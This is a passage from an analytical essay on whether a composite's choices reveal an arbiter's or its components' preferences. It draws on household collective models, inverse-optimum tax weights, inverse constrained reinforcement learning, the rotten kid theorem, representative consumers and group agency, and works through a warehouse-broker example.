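Raising A's outside option shows only whether the arbiter needs A's consent. Lowering it reveals more about the arbiter's motives, because only a selfish arbiter takes advantage of A's weaker position. But the observer has to look at new deals, since even a selfish arbiter may be keeping to terms it promised earlier.

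Changing the stakes distinguishes the two arbiters because the selfish one already gives A as little as it can. When an outsider takes a fifth of what the arbiter keeps, the selfish arbiter still has to give A 0.25. The caring arbiter gives A more, because keeping the good is now worth less to it. The caring arbiter's weight on A stays at 1, while the selfish arbiter's multiplier falls from 1 to 0.8.

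If side payments are unrestricted, neither test works when an observer sees only actions. With such payments, the selfish warehouse broker chose malt in both years, and an arbiter that cared equally about all three parties would do the same. If letting the building earned the broker another 4, both arbiters would switch to letting. The outside options affect only the payments. The selfish broker changed the payments when rents rose, but an arbiter that weighted everyone equally would have had no reason to, so an observer who could see the money might still tell them apart.

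The arbiter's beliefs matter when it has to rely on reports. In the earlier trading example, the seller's value lay between 0 and 1, and the broker believed the buyer's lay either between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 2. The table gives the smallest gap between the two values at which each arbiter allows a trade.

| Arbiter | Buyer between 0 and 1 | Buyer between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both values | 0 | 0 |
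| Relies on reports, wants the largest gains without a subsidy | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Relies on reports, wants profit | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the gap is 0.3, even the benevolent arbiter allows the trade under the first belief and refuses it under the second. A change in the arbiter's decisions when its beliefs change therefore shows that it relies on reports, but not that it is selfish. An observer who knows what the arbiter believes can tell the two motives apart by how large a gap it requires. An arbiter that knows both values makes every beneficial trade whether or not it wants profit, because a selfish one can keep the whole gain.

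### Households and the single utility function

Economists have studied a similar problem in households for decades. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, note that the standard theory of demand describes individuals, although researchers usually apply it to whole households. Their *collective* setting assumes only that household decisions are efficient, however the members reach them, whereas the *unitary* model assumes that the household maximizes one utility function.

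The unitary model makes a prediction about prices. Let qᵢ be the amount of good i that a household buys, pⱼ the price of good j and y the household's total spending. The *Slutsky matrix* has the entries

Sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂qᵢ/∂y.

Each entry Sᵢⱼ measures how purchases of good i respond when good j becomes slightly more expensive and the household gets just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. If the household maximizes a single utility function, the matrix is symmetric, so Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ. With this compensation, a small rise in the price of tea would then change coffee purchases by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee would change tea purchases.

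In a collective household with two members, let μ be one member's Pareto weight relative to the other's. If μ never changed, the household would behave like a single maximizer and the matrix would be symmetric. But prices and income can affect what each member could get elsewhere, and so can change μ. This adds a second term:

Sᵢⱼ = (a symmetric part) + αᵢβⱼ,

where αᵢ is the effect of μ on purchases of good i, and βⱼ is the effect of a compensated rise in pⱼ on μ. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of the same list of numbers, because every price affects the balance of power through the single number μ. A household with k members has k − 1 relative weights, so the added matrix has rank at most k − 1.

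Testing the two-member version requires at least five goods. With four or fewer, we can always write the matrix as the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank one, as long as the household spends its whole budget and buys the same quantities when all prices and its budget double.

Using Canadian data, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They could not reject the hypothesis that the couples' departure from symmetry had rank one. The single people are an important control because a poor statistical model of demand might have led to a rejection for them too. Similarly, a French household survey gave evidence against the unitary model but not against efficiency.

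### Counting the parties

Estimating a Slutsky matrix requires assumptions about the shape of demand. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, avoid these assumptions with conditions that use only observed prices and quantities, much like the revealed-preference tests for one person.

To see how such a test can work, suppose a household buys one packet of coffee in the first week, one of tea in the second and one of cocoa in the third. Each week, the drink it buys costs 3 and the other two cost 1 each. One person with stable tastes wouldn't do this, since choosing coffee when tea is cheaper implies preferring coffee to tea, and the second week's choice implies the reverse.

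Two people with stable tastes wouldn't do it either, if their decisions are efficient and each is better off when the household has more of anything. In the first week, at least one of them must prefer coffee to tea, or they could have bought tea and had money left over. In the second week, at least one must prefer tea to coffee. The same is true of every pair of drinks, so the two people must rank the three drinks in opposite orders. The same drink is then in the middle for both. Suppose it is tea, and that one person likes coffee best and the other cocoa. In the second week, they could have bought both coffee and cocoa for 2 instead of tea for 3, and both would have been better off.

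Three people could produce these choices if each wanted a different drink and had the most influence in a different week. The test therefore sets a minimum number of parties whose interests the household serves.

Suppose an arbiter takes its fee in cash and spends only as much of the remaining budget as it must to keep two components from leaving. The recorded purchases are then efficient for the two components, and the household passes the two-member test. The arbiter may have taken most of the gains, but an observer can't tell this from the purchases. If a coffee supplier pays the arbiter a commission, however, the arbiter has preferences about what the household buys. It then counts as a third party, and the departure from symmetry can have rank two.

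Passing the collective test therefore doesn't show who is in charge. Spouses who bargain, a benevolent head of the household and a selfish arbiter who knows everyone's tastes can all make efficient choices. Failing the test isn't clear evidence against an arbiter either, because an arbiter that relies on members' reports may refuse trades that would benefit everyone. In Burkina Faso, households farmed women's plots less intensively than men's, which suggests that they allocated resources inefficiently. Private information is one possible reason, but the pattern could also arise without an arbiter.

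It also matters who benefits from a purchase, and market data may not show this. *An Afriat Theorem for the collective model of household consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2008) proves that such data can't show whether household members consume goods privately or share them, though the data can contradict the assumption that each member has diminishing returns. An observer who sees a household buy more coffee therefore can't always tell whether an arbiter bought it to gain one member's consent or to provide something for everyone.

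The closest thing to the outside-option test uses *distribution factors*, which affect the members' bargaining power but not their tastes or joint budget. The divorce law reforms were a distribution factor for couples who were already married. *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) examines what researchers can test and identify with such factors. A unitary household wouldn't respond to them. A two-member collective household can respond, but only through μ, so different factors must have proportional effects. Suppose a rise in the wife's share of income increases spending on children's clothes by 20 and cuts spending on tobacco by 10. A legal reform that increases spending on clothes by 40 must then cut spending on tobacco by 20.

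A third party with its own preferences about purchases would add a second relative weight, so the effects of two distribution factors would no longer have to be proportional. If they are not proportional, the arbiter might be earning a commission, or one of the supposed distribution factors might have changed somebody's tastes. Paid work, for example, can change what a person wants to buy as well as their bargaining power.

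### Welfare weights from tax schedules

Economists have also tried to infer a government's aims from its taxes. Suppose a tax cut that gives some income group another dollar costs the treasury only 80 cents, because lower rates encourage the group to earn more. The government would cut the group's taxes further if it valued that dollar at more than 80 cents of revenue, and raise them if it valued the dollar at less. Economists using the *inverse-optimum method* assume that the government has already chosen the best tax schedule by its own standards, so they assign the group a welfare weight of 0.8.

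The answer depends on how strongly people respond to taxes. For the top tax bracket, a standard formula gives the weight as

g = 1 − a × e × τ/(1 − τ),

where τ is the tax rate, e is the percentage by which top incomes rise when earners keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar, and a is a number that is higher when very large incomes are rarer. Let τ be 60 percent and a be 2. If e is 0.2, the weight on the rich is 0.4. If e is 0.4, the weight is −0.2, which means that the government could make the rich better off *and* collect more revenue by cutting the rate, but doesn't. The same tax schedule can therefore suggest mild concern for the rich or hostility towards them, depending on an estimate of how they behave. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro found this sensitivity when they applied the method to France: weights on high incomes could turn negative if they assumed a strong response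 to taxes.

This is the problem of private information again. The tax authority sees what people earn but not what they could earn, so a highly productive person can pose as a less productive one by working less. An analyst has to subtract the cost of preventing this before attributing the rest of the tax schedule to the government's values, and any error in the estimated cost becomes an error in the inferred weights.

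In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) applied the method to parties' detailed election proposals. Every party gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. In an earlier version, Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016) estimated a slightly negative weight on the rich, because all the parties proposed top tax rates above the one that would raise the most revenue.

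These weights make more sense as a way to keep voters' support than as moral ideals. Few moral theories favour middle-income people over the poor, and it would be surprising if every party in the country held one that did. But a party that taxes middle-income voters heavily may lose them to a rival. Jacobs and colleagues also think political considerations are key to explaining the results.

They also found that the parties' weights hardly differed from those implied by the existing tax system. This makes it harder still to treat the weights as goals, since parties with different supporters presumably want different things. But it doesn't show which constraint made the proposals so similar. The parties may have competed for the same voters, or started from the existing schedule and changed little. To separate these explanations, we would need to see whether the proposals changed when middle-income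 voters found it easier or harder to switch parties.

Nathaniel Hendren, another economist, uses inverse-optimum weights to measure economic efficiency. In his approach, a group's weight is what it costs the government to give that group a dollar through the tax system. An analyst can use these costs to compare policies without assuming that the weights reflect any politician's values. Lagrange multipliers are ambiguous in the same way, since they may or may not reflect someone's values.

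### Goals and decision procedures

All these methods assume that the decision-maker is good at pursuing its own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents its goals, and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

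Suppose the broker rents out the warehouse. It may have chosen this option because it likes it best, or it may like it least and always choose the option it likes least. It may also have no goals and rent out the warehouse from habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the strange ones, because some of them are among the simplest. A description of the habit, for instance, only has to describe the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so the explanation that the broker wants the opposite and always fails is about as simple as the one in which it succeeds. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help either. The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about which goals or planners are reasonable, and can't get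 these from behaviour alone.

The three tests rely on assumptions of this kind, namely that the arbiter optimizes and that its goals don't refer to the outside options. But an arbiter might sincerely believe that each component deserves exactly what it could get elsewhere. It would give A 0.36 when A's outside option rose to 0.6 and 0.16 when that option fell to 0.4, and it would ignore its own stakes. In the sharing example, no experiment of this kind could distinguish it from the selfish arbiter. An observer might still dismiss this belief as implausible, or find evidence in the arbiter's correspondence, but would then be using more than the arbiter's choices.

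### Learning goals and constraints together

Even if we assume the agent optimizes, we still have to separate what it wants from what limits it. Machine-learning researchers face this problem when they train systems on demonstrations by an expert. They use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer a reward function from the expert's behaviour, and *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* to infer the limits the expert respects.

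*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with two actions. The second action is worth 2 more than the first, but the agent also gets a bonus for being unpredictable, so it mixes them. Without a safety rule, it would choose the second action 88 percent of the time. With a rule that limits this to 75 percent, it chooses the second action exactly 75 percent of the time.

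An observer who didn't know about the rule would conclude that the second action was worth only about 1.10 more, since an unconstrained agent with that reward would also choose it 75 percent of the time. Knowing the rule, the observer could conclude only that the difference was at least 1.10. Raising the limit to 80 percent, which is another form of the outside-option test, would distinguish the two agents, because one with a difference of 1.10 would stay at 75 percent while the actual agent would move to 80.

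Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when a bonus of this kind makes the best behaviour unique, a constrained agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward is reduced by each constrained quantity times its multiplier. They also prove, under some technical conditions, that a learned reward reliably predicts behaviour under new constraints and slightly different circumstances only if it equals the true reward plus a constant.

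Behaviour alone doesn't provide such a match. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies a reward only up to a "potential", even without any constraints. We can think of a potential as a credit that the agent receives on reaching a situation and repays with interest on leaving it. The credits and repayments cancel out over time, so they don't affect what the agent does.

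Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition that guarantees exact recovery. The observer must limit the possible rewards to combinations of certain features, and no nonzero combination of those features may equal a combination of potentials and constraint costs. For an arbiter, the cost in a participation constraint is the negative of the component's utility, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the arbiter's goal might include that utility. To use it, an observer would have to assume that the arbiter doesn't care about the component, which is what the observer wants to find out.

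*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that infinitely many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Some researchers get a unique answer by assuming that both are weighted sums of known features, but the answer is then only as reliable as that assumption.

More varied demonstrations can help. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations from agents with different goals but the same constraints, such as drivers who take different routes and obey the same rules. The constraints limit average costs, so any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe. The method combines the demonstrated behaviours to build a set known to be safe, without learning what each driver wanted.

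They also prove that there may be no single penalty that explains how two agents with different known rewards respond to the same constraint. For a similar reason, the selfish arbiter's multiplier fell from 1 to 0.8 when its stakes changed. If several arbiters with different commissions deal with the same components, and no fixed weights explain all their choices, that is evidence that the arbiters face a constraint.

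The choice between a penalty and a constraint also matters for prediction. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that learn a correction to the reward with methods that learn the constraint explicitly. Its bound on the data needed is higher for explicit constraints by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, or about 100 if γ is 0.9. But explicit constraints are more reliable when rewards or the environment change, because the change can outweigh a learned correction and make the agent unsafe.

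Even an explicit constraint may not carry over to new circumstances. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that what these methods learn depends on how the environment works. For example, a driver avoids hitting a wall, but also avoids approaching it too fast to brake in time. Better brakes would change the second limit. Similarly, an arbiter may avoid an acceptable step because it would later lead a component to leave. An observer might then wrongly conclude that the component objected to the step itself.

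An observer who knows the agent's reward can learn about its constraints from the opportunities it passes up. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate behaviours close to the expert's that would have earned more reward, and treat them as evidence of what the constraint forbids. In simulated robot-control tasks, this worked better than earlier methods that learn from a fixed set of data, and it didn't require examples of unsafe behaviour. A neighbour who knew the broker's commissions could reason the same way. In the first year, the broker earned 4 from letting when malt would have paid 5, so somebody must have been able to refuse malt. But the inference works only if the broker cares about nothing except the commission. A broker fond of the bakery might have turned malt down without any threat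 from its owner.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer the goals and the constraints together. They simulated two kinds of traveller crossing a six-by-six grid, one preferring grass and the other rocks, with neither able to enter water. From 20 unlabelled journeys, their method grouped the travellers by preference and correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden, because no traveller had happened to visit them. A neighbour could likewise conclude that splitting the warehouse was forbidden, because the broker never did it. Both owners would have accepted a split in either year, but the broker always had a more profitable option.

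## Whose preferences the choices reveal

In the first year, the broker rented out the warehouse, which was nobody's first choice. Both owners would have preferred to split it, and the broker would have preferred to fill it with malt. An observer could attribute the choice to the broker, who made it; to the owners, whose refusals ruled out flour and malt; or to no one.

### The case for the arbiter

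The argument that the choices reveal the arbiter's preferences has three premises. The arbiter alone makes the choices, it always picks the option it likes best among those the components will accept, and limits on a chooser aren't part of what the chooser wants. When a shopper buys margarine because butter costs too much, we learn about the shopper's tastes at those prices. We don't usually think we have learned what the dairy wants, even though it could have charged less.

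In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) makes a related argument about families. The family in his model has a *head*, a member who cares enough about the others to give them money. Suppose the head wants a third of the family's income to go to a child.

| Head earns | Child earns | Gift | Child consumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

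As long as the head is giving, it doesn't matter who earns the money. Becker concludes that the family maximizes a consistent utility function, the head's. The head doesn't need to control anyone for this, because a dictator with the same preferences would choose the same division. But in the last row, the head would like to take 10 from the child and can't.

The child could refuse the gift and live on its earnings, so those earnings are its outside option. Its participation constraint is slack in the first two rows and binds in the last. Becker's conclusion therefore holds when the head gives the child more than the minimum it would accept, which a self-interested arbiter avoids whenever it can.

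Becker also argues that selfish family members will act in the family's interest, a result known as the *rotten kid theorem*. Suppose the child in the first row can give up 6 of its own income to raise the head's by 12. The family's income rises from 90 to 96, and the child's third of it rises from 30 to 32, so even a selfish child will do it.

A component under a self-interested arbiter has no such incentive. If the arbiter pays the bakery only its outside option, the bakery gains nothing by making the warehouse more productive, but it does gain by improving its outside option. With side payments, it could spend 1 on finding better storage elsewhere and raise its outside option by 2. The bakery would then be 1 better off, but the three parties together would be 1 worse off.

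The theorem can fail even when the head is generous. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, explains that it generally fails if the children care about what they do as well as what they consume. Suppose a head divides the family's money between two children to maximize √u₁ + √u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the children's utilities. Each unit of money normally gives either child 1 unit of utility. If the first child takes time off work, each unit of money gives that child 1.5 units of utility, but the family earns less.

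| First child | Family income | Money for each child | Utility of each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 60 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Takes time off | 40 | 24, 16 | 36, 16 |

The first child takes time off because each unit of money then pleases that child more, so the head gives the child a larger share. All three would be better off if the first child worked and received 36, which would leave the second with 24 instead of 16. But once the first child has worked, the head will divide the money equally, so the child has no reason to work.

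Bergstrom's 1989 paper, *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, shows that the theorem requires a form of transferable utility. In general, child i's utility must have the form A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a), where a lists everybody's actions and xᵢ is the child's money. The factor A can vary with the actions but must be the same for every child. In the example, A is 1.5 for one child and 1 for the other. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) shows that a looser condition can be enough if the head also treats the children's utilities as substitutes. Without such a condition, the head's utility function explains how the family divides its money, but not everything the family does.

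The main objection to the arbiter's claim is that binding constraints hide its tastes. In the sharing example, an arbiter that disliked A, or gave A's utility any weight below 1, would have given A the same 0.25, so the share reveals very little about the arbiter. The comparison with shopping also fails, because we can see the price of butter but often can't see what the components would refuse.

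### Arbiters that can be replaced

The arbiter may be more like a tool the components use if they can replace it. An arbiter that serves them badly loses the job, so the choices that last are the ones the components want. Whether this argument works depends on what rival arbiters can offer.

Suppose several brokers would earn the same commissions from the warehouse, side payments are possible, and the numbers in the original table are sums of money. The brokers compete by offering the owners a use of the building plus payments, until the winner's rent (what it gains by having the job) is zero. Filling the building with malt creates the largest total, 17, of which 5 is commission, so the winning broker offers malt and passes the whole 17 to the owners. A broker without rivals would also choose malt in the first year, but would leave the owners with only 8.

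So competition gives the owners 9 more without changing the use of the building. The composite still maximizes a total that includes the brokers' payoffs. The owners' utilities add up to 12 for each of flour, splitting and malt, so malt is best only because of the commission. If every broker's commission on flour rose from 1 to 6, the total for flour would be 18 and the winning broker would offer flour, although it would still earn no rent.

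The brokers may also differ. Suppose only one of them gets 6 from flour. That broker can outbid the others by offering the owners slightly more than 17, and it keeps almost 1. With side payments, the job goes to the broker that can create the largest total, and its rent is the amount by which its total exceeds its closest rival's. A broker with zero rent is easy to replace, but its tastes may still affect the choice.

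Without side payments, competition between brokers removes options that are worse for both owners, but it doesn't settle disputes between them. In the first year, it changes the use of the building, because any broker who proposes letting will lose to one who proposes splitting, which both owners prefer. A broker still earns 2 from splitting, which is better than not having the job. In the second year, the bakery will accept malt, and the owners disagree about whether to hire a broker who promises malt or one who promises to split the building.

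The same is true when arbiters compete to divide one unit between A and B. The winning arbiter keeps nothing, and each component needs at least 0.25 to match its outside option, a utility of 0.5, so any division that gives A between 0.25 and 0.75 is possible. Each such division maximizes α√a + √b for some relative weight α on A, from about 0.58 to 1.73. The rule A and B use to appoint an arbiter has to determine the weight.

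Dismissing an arbiter may also be expensive. If changing brokers costs the owners 3, the current broker can keep a rent of up to 3. Similarly, the ruler in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues keeps a share of output even though the citizens can vote the ruler out.

### Do all the components gain?

We might call the arbiter the components' instrument only if every component gains from belonging to the composite. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo study when this is possible. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, treat a higher probability as a stronger preference, and define the agent's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because training a neural network usually amounts to maximizing it.

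A *logarithmic pool* raises each agent's probabilities to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies them across agents, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A *linear pool* takes a weighted average of them. The table applies both pools, with equal weights, to two agents who have the same favourite outcome. Under each pool, the two agents have the same expected welfare, which is shown in the last column.

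| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 8% | 2% | 90% | −0.375 |
| Agent 2 alone | 2% | 8% | 90% | −0.375 |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.1% | 4.1% | 91.8% | −0.360 |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.417 |

Both agents gain from the logarithmic pool, because multiplying their probabilities reduces the chance of outcomes that either dislikes and so favours the outcome they both want. The linear pool leaves both worse off, and Lee and colleagues prove that such a pool can never benefit one agent without harming another. They compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random, because each agent's probabilities apply with a chance equal to its weight.

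With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool fails too. If one agent gives the first outcome a 90 percent probability and the other gives it 60 percent, the pooled probability lies in between, so the first agent loses. With three or more outcomes, every member of some groups can gain, as in the table, but in other groups no positive weights make every member gain.

Even when every member of a group benefits from joining it, a subagent within one of those members can lose. If the bakery is a partnership, for example, its consent doesn't show that both partners are better off.

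Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent that gives every outcome a positive probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents whose logarithmic pool gives back the original probabilities. This makes it hard to attribute behaviour to particular components from the behaviour alone, because many different sets of components would fit. Their test of who gains compares the pool with what an agent aims at, whereas a participation constraint uses the agent's outside option, which is what it could actually get alone. A component with ambitious aims and poor alternatives might therefore willingly join a composite that fails the test.

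### A ranking that nobody holds

The choices may also fit a ranking that belongs to none of the parties. Jensen and Meckling (1976) complain that economists treat a firm as a "black box" that maximizes profit, without explaining how its participants' conflicting aims produce this result. They describe the firm instead as a legal fiction that connects a set of contracts. The firm's behavior is the equilibrium of the signers' aims, so on this view the firm, like a market, has no aims of its own.

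Even so, the firm's behaviour doesn't have to look erratic. Economists often model all the consumers in an economy as one *representative consumer*, whose purchases equal their combined purchases. Kirman (1992) points out in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that the representative can prefer one situation to another even when every actual consumer has the opposite preference.

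Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, gives an example with two consumers who have equal incomes and buy two goods. If the price of the first good doubles, each consumer needs 75 percent more income to be as well off as before. But the representative consumer, whose utility function fits their combined purchases at all prices and incomes, needs only about 12 percent more.

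Suppose the price doubles and everybody's income rises by 50 percent. The representative prefers the new situation because 50 is more than 12, but both consumers prefer the old one because 50 is less than 75.

The reversal arises because the consumers need different compensation along the way. When the price has risen by 10 percent, the first consumer needs 8 percent more income and the second needs 7.5 percent. The compensation calculated from their combined purchases is in between, so it leaves the first consumer slightly worse off. Jerison designed both consumers to buy much less of the first good when they are worse off than at the start. This drop in purchases makes the next price rise look less costly to them than it is, and the calculated compensation soon falls short for both.

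A simpler example shows the logic. Suppose an observer sees a composite choose B when M is also available, and M when A is also available, but never sees it choose between A and B. Its two components have these rankings:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A | M |
| Middle | B | A |
| Worst | M | B |

The observer concludes that the composite prefers B to M and M to A, and therefore B to A. Component 1 agrees about B and M, and component 2 agrees about M and A, but both prefer A to B. A purchase reveals a preference directly when the buyer could have afforded the other bundle. Jerison proves that at least one consumer must share any preference that the representative's purchases reveal in this way. A conflict with every consumer appears only when we combine several choices that different consumers agree with.

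If an arbiter made these choices, the ranking they reveal might be the arbiter's. But Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, shows that consumers' combined demand can look like a single consumer's even when the distribution of income isn't optimal for any social welfare function. Jerison's example has no arbiter, and no planner need be maximizing anything.

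Such large reversals probably aren't typical. In Jerison's example, both consumers buy less of the second good as their incomes rise. With the utility functions that macroeconomists commonly use, the conflicts are much smaller. In two examples based on a familiar model of economic growth, the actual consumers needed at most 3.4 percent more than the representative. So a single function may reasonably approximate what the members want, but its consistency doesn't guarantee that it does.

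A single function also rarely fits at all. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a representative can inherit the structure of a population's preferences only under strong restrictions, including that individual utilities are linear in what people receive. Kirman argues that a representative who fits the data before a policy change may no longer fit afterwards, because the change affects people differently. Such a representative resembles the composite whose weights change with its components' outside options.

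### Groups with attitudes of their own

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups really are agents, whose attitudes aren't simply those of their members. Their argument starts from a problem with majority voting. Suppose three partners agree that they should buy a second warehouse if and only if demand will grow and the price is fair.

| | Demand will grow | Price is fair | Buy |
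|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Partner 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each partner is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for buying and a majority rejects the purchase. To be consistent, the partnership has to overrule a majority on something. If it votes only on the two reasons and acts on the result, it will buy the warehouse even though two of the three partners think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group organized to keep its attitudes consistent can hold views that most of its members reject. These views still depend on what the members think and how they have organized themselves, so the group doesn't need a mind separate from theirs.

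This gives us a reason to deny that every composite is a legal fiction, but it gives little support for thinking that the warehouse composite is more than one. Neither the broker nor the owners had any reason to see the broker's switch from letting to malt as an inconsistency they should correct. The pizza composite is a better candidate if David and John sign the contract for the compromise ranking. That ranking belongs to neither of them, and it continues to govern their joint choices when one of them wants to depart from it.

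*Interpretivists*, most prominently Daniel Dennett, set a lower standard. They count a system as having beliefs and desires if attributing them reliably predicts what it does, as Kulveit's working test does for groups. By this standard, Jerison's pair of consumers would have a preference about the doubled price, even though both members have the opposite one. An interpretivist could accept this, because the pattern in the pair's purchases is real and interpretivism doesn't require the pair's desires to match anyone else's.

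For a composite with an arbiter, we also have to compare the predictions we get by attributing desires to the whole with those we get by attributing desires to the parts. No single ranking of the four uses predicts the choices in both years at the original warehouse, but the broker's ranking together with the owners' outside options does. Interpretivism therefore supports attributing preferences to the broker and the owners. The case for treating the composite as one agent is much stronger with unrestricted side payments, because one utility function then predicts the building's use in both years, and separating the parties helps only to predict the payments.

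### Whose change of taste would matter?

We can make the question more precise by imagining a change in one party's preferences while everything else stays fixed. Suppose the composite chose x and rejected y. If it would have chosen y had that party valued y differently, the rejection of y depended on that party's preferences.

In the warehouse's first year, this test gives a different answer for each of the rejected uses.

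| The broker chose letting over | Whose valuation would have to change | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The broker's | Both owners would already accept it |
| Malt | The bakery's | The broker already prefers it |
| Flour | The broker's and the brewery's | The broker doesn't want it and the brewery refuses it |

The choice of letting over splitting therefore reveals the broker's preference, while the choice of letting over malt reveals the bakery's preference for its outside option. If we attributed the whole ranking to one party, we would get at least one of these comparisons wrong.

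The case of flour shows why it isn't enough to consider changing one party's preferences at a time. If the brewery became willing to accept flour, the broker still wouldn't choose it, and if the broker came to love flour, the brewery would still refuse it. Both parties' preferences matter, so we need to look for the smallest group of parties whose tastes would have to change together for the choice to change.

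We also can't use the test to determine which party had more influence. The bakery would accept malt if its utility for malt rose by 2, and the broker would split the building if its utility for splitting rose by slightly more than 2. These numbers are on different scales, so we can't conclude that the two parties had about the same influence.

### Three hard cases

Suppose first that no constraint binds. If both owners' outside options are worth 1, the broker chooses malt, and neither owner is close to leaving. Small changes in the owners' preferences have no effect, but the broker would let the building instead if that became worth more to it than malt. The choices here most plausibly reveal the arbiter's preferences, as they do the head's in Becker's family while the head is giving. A large enough change in the owners' preferences could still matter. For example, the bakery would leave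 if malt were worth only 0.5 to it.

If every constraint binds, whose preferences the choices reveal depends on how much freedom the constraints leave the arbiter. In the sharing example, the arbiter chooses two shares, a and b, and the two binding constraints, √a = 0.5 and √b = 0.5, determine both. If A came to like the good 10 percent more, so that its utility was 1.1√a, its share would fall from 0.25 to about 0.21, but neither share would change if the arbiter came to value what it keeps 10 percent more. The shares therefore reveal the components' preferences, even though the arbiter keeps half the good.

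Now suppose the arbiter also chooses the colour of the packaging, which the components don't care about. The colour then depends only on the arbiter's taste. In general, an arbiter that can vary d quantities under n independent binding constraints has d − n left to choose freely. When n is smaller than d, a single decision can reveal the components' preferences in some respects and the arbiter's in others.

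When rivals compete to be the arbiter, the case that the choices reveal the components' preferences is strongest if there are no side payments. In the first year, the brokers have to offer splitting, and a broker that came to prefer letting would lose the job. If the bakery instead came to prefer letting, the brewery would still prefer splitting, and the outcome would depend on the owners' rule for appointing a broker, which isn't anyone's preference.

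When several identical brokers can make side payments to become the arbiter, a change in one broker's tastes can alter the choice only if it makes that broker the highest bidder. If one broker lost its commission on malt, a rival would take the job and still choose malt. If the same broker came to value flour at 7, the total for flour would be 19, and it would win the job and choose flour. Either raising or lowering the commission that all the brokers share can change the choice, so we again have to consider changing several parties' payoffs together.

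### Explaining a choice and judging welfare

Even a good explanation of a composite's choices may reveal little about anyone's welfare. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) distinguishes a *positive* representative consumer, whose preferences fit the combined demand, from a *normative* one, whose preferences are also relevant to welfare. Jerison's representative consumer is positive but not normative.

Even when the representative consumer's preferences never conflict with everyone's at once, they can give the wrong measure of how much people gain. Suppose an economy always spends half its money on tea and half on coffee. Everyone might split their money equally between the two, or half the people might buy only tea and the other half only coffee. If everyone has the same income, total purchases are the same in both cases at any prices.

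Suppose the price of tea then halves. If their utility is the square root of tea times coffee, people who divide their money equally between the drinks gain as much as they would from a 41 percent rise in income. In the other population, the tea drinkers gain the equivalent of a doubling of income and the coffee drinkers gain nothing, so the average gain is 50 percent. Treating either population as a single representative consumer gives a gain of 41 percent. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) proves more generally that when preferences are *homothetic*, meaning that each person would buy goods in the same proportions at any income, the representative's utility gives the lowest estimate of the gains that is consistent with the combined demand.

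If the owners understand the deal and are free to leave, their consent shows that letting the warehouse is at least as good for each of them as leaving. But the choice of letting over splitting is no evidence that letting is better for them, since both would have been better off splitting. With side payments, the broker chooses malt in the first year whether or not it has rivals. The owners receive a total of 8 in one case and 17 in the other, and a neighbour who sees only the malt can't tell which total they received.
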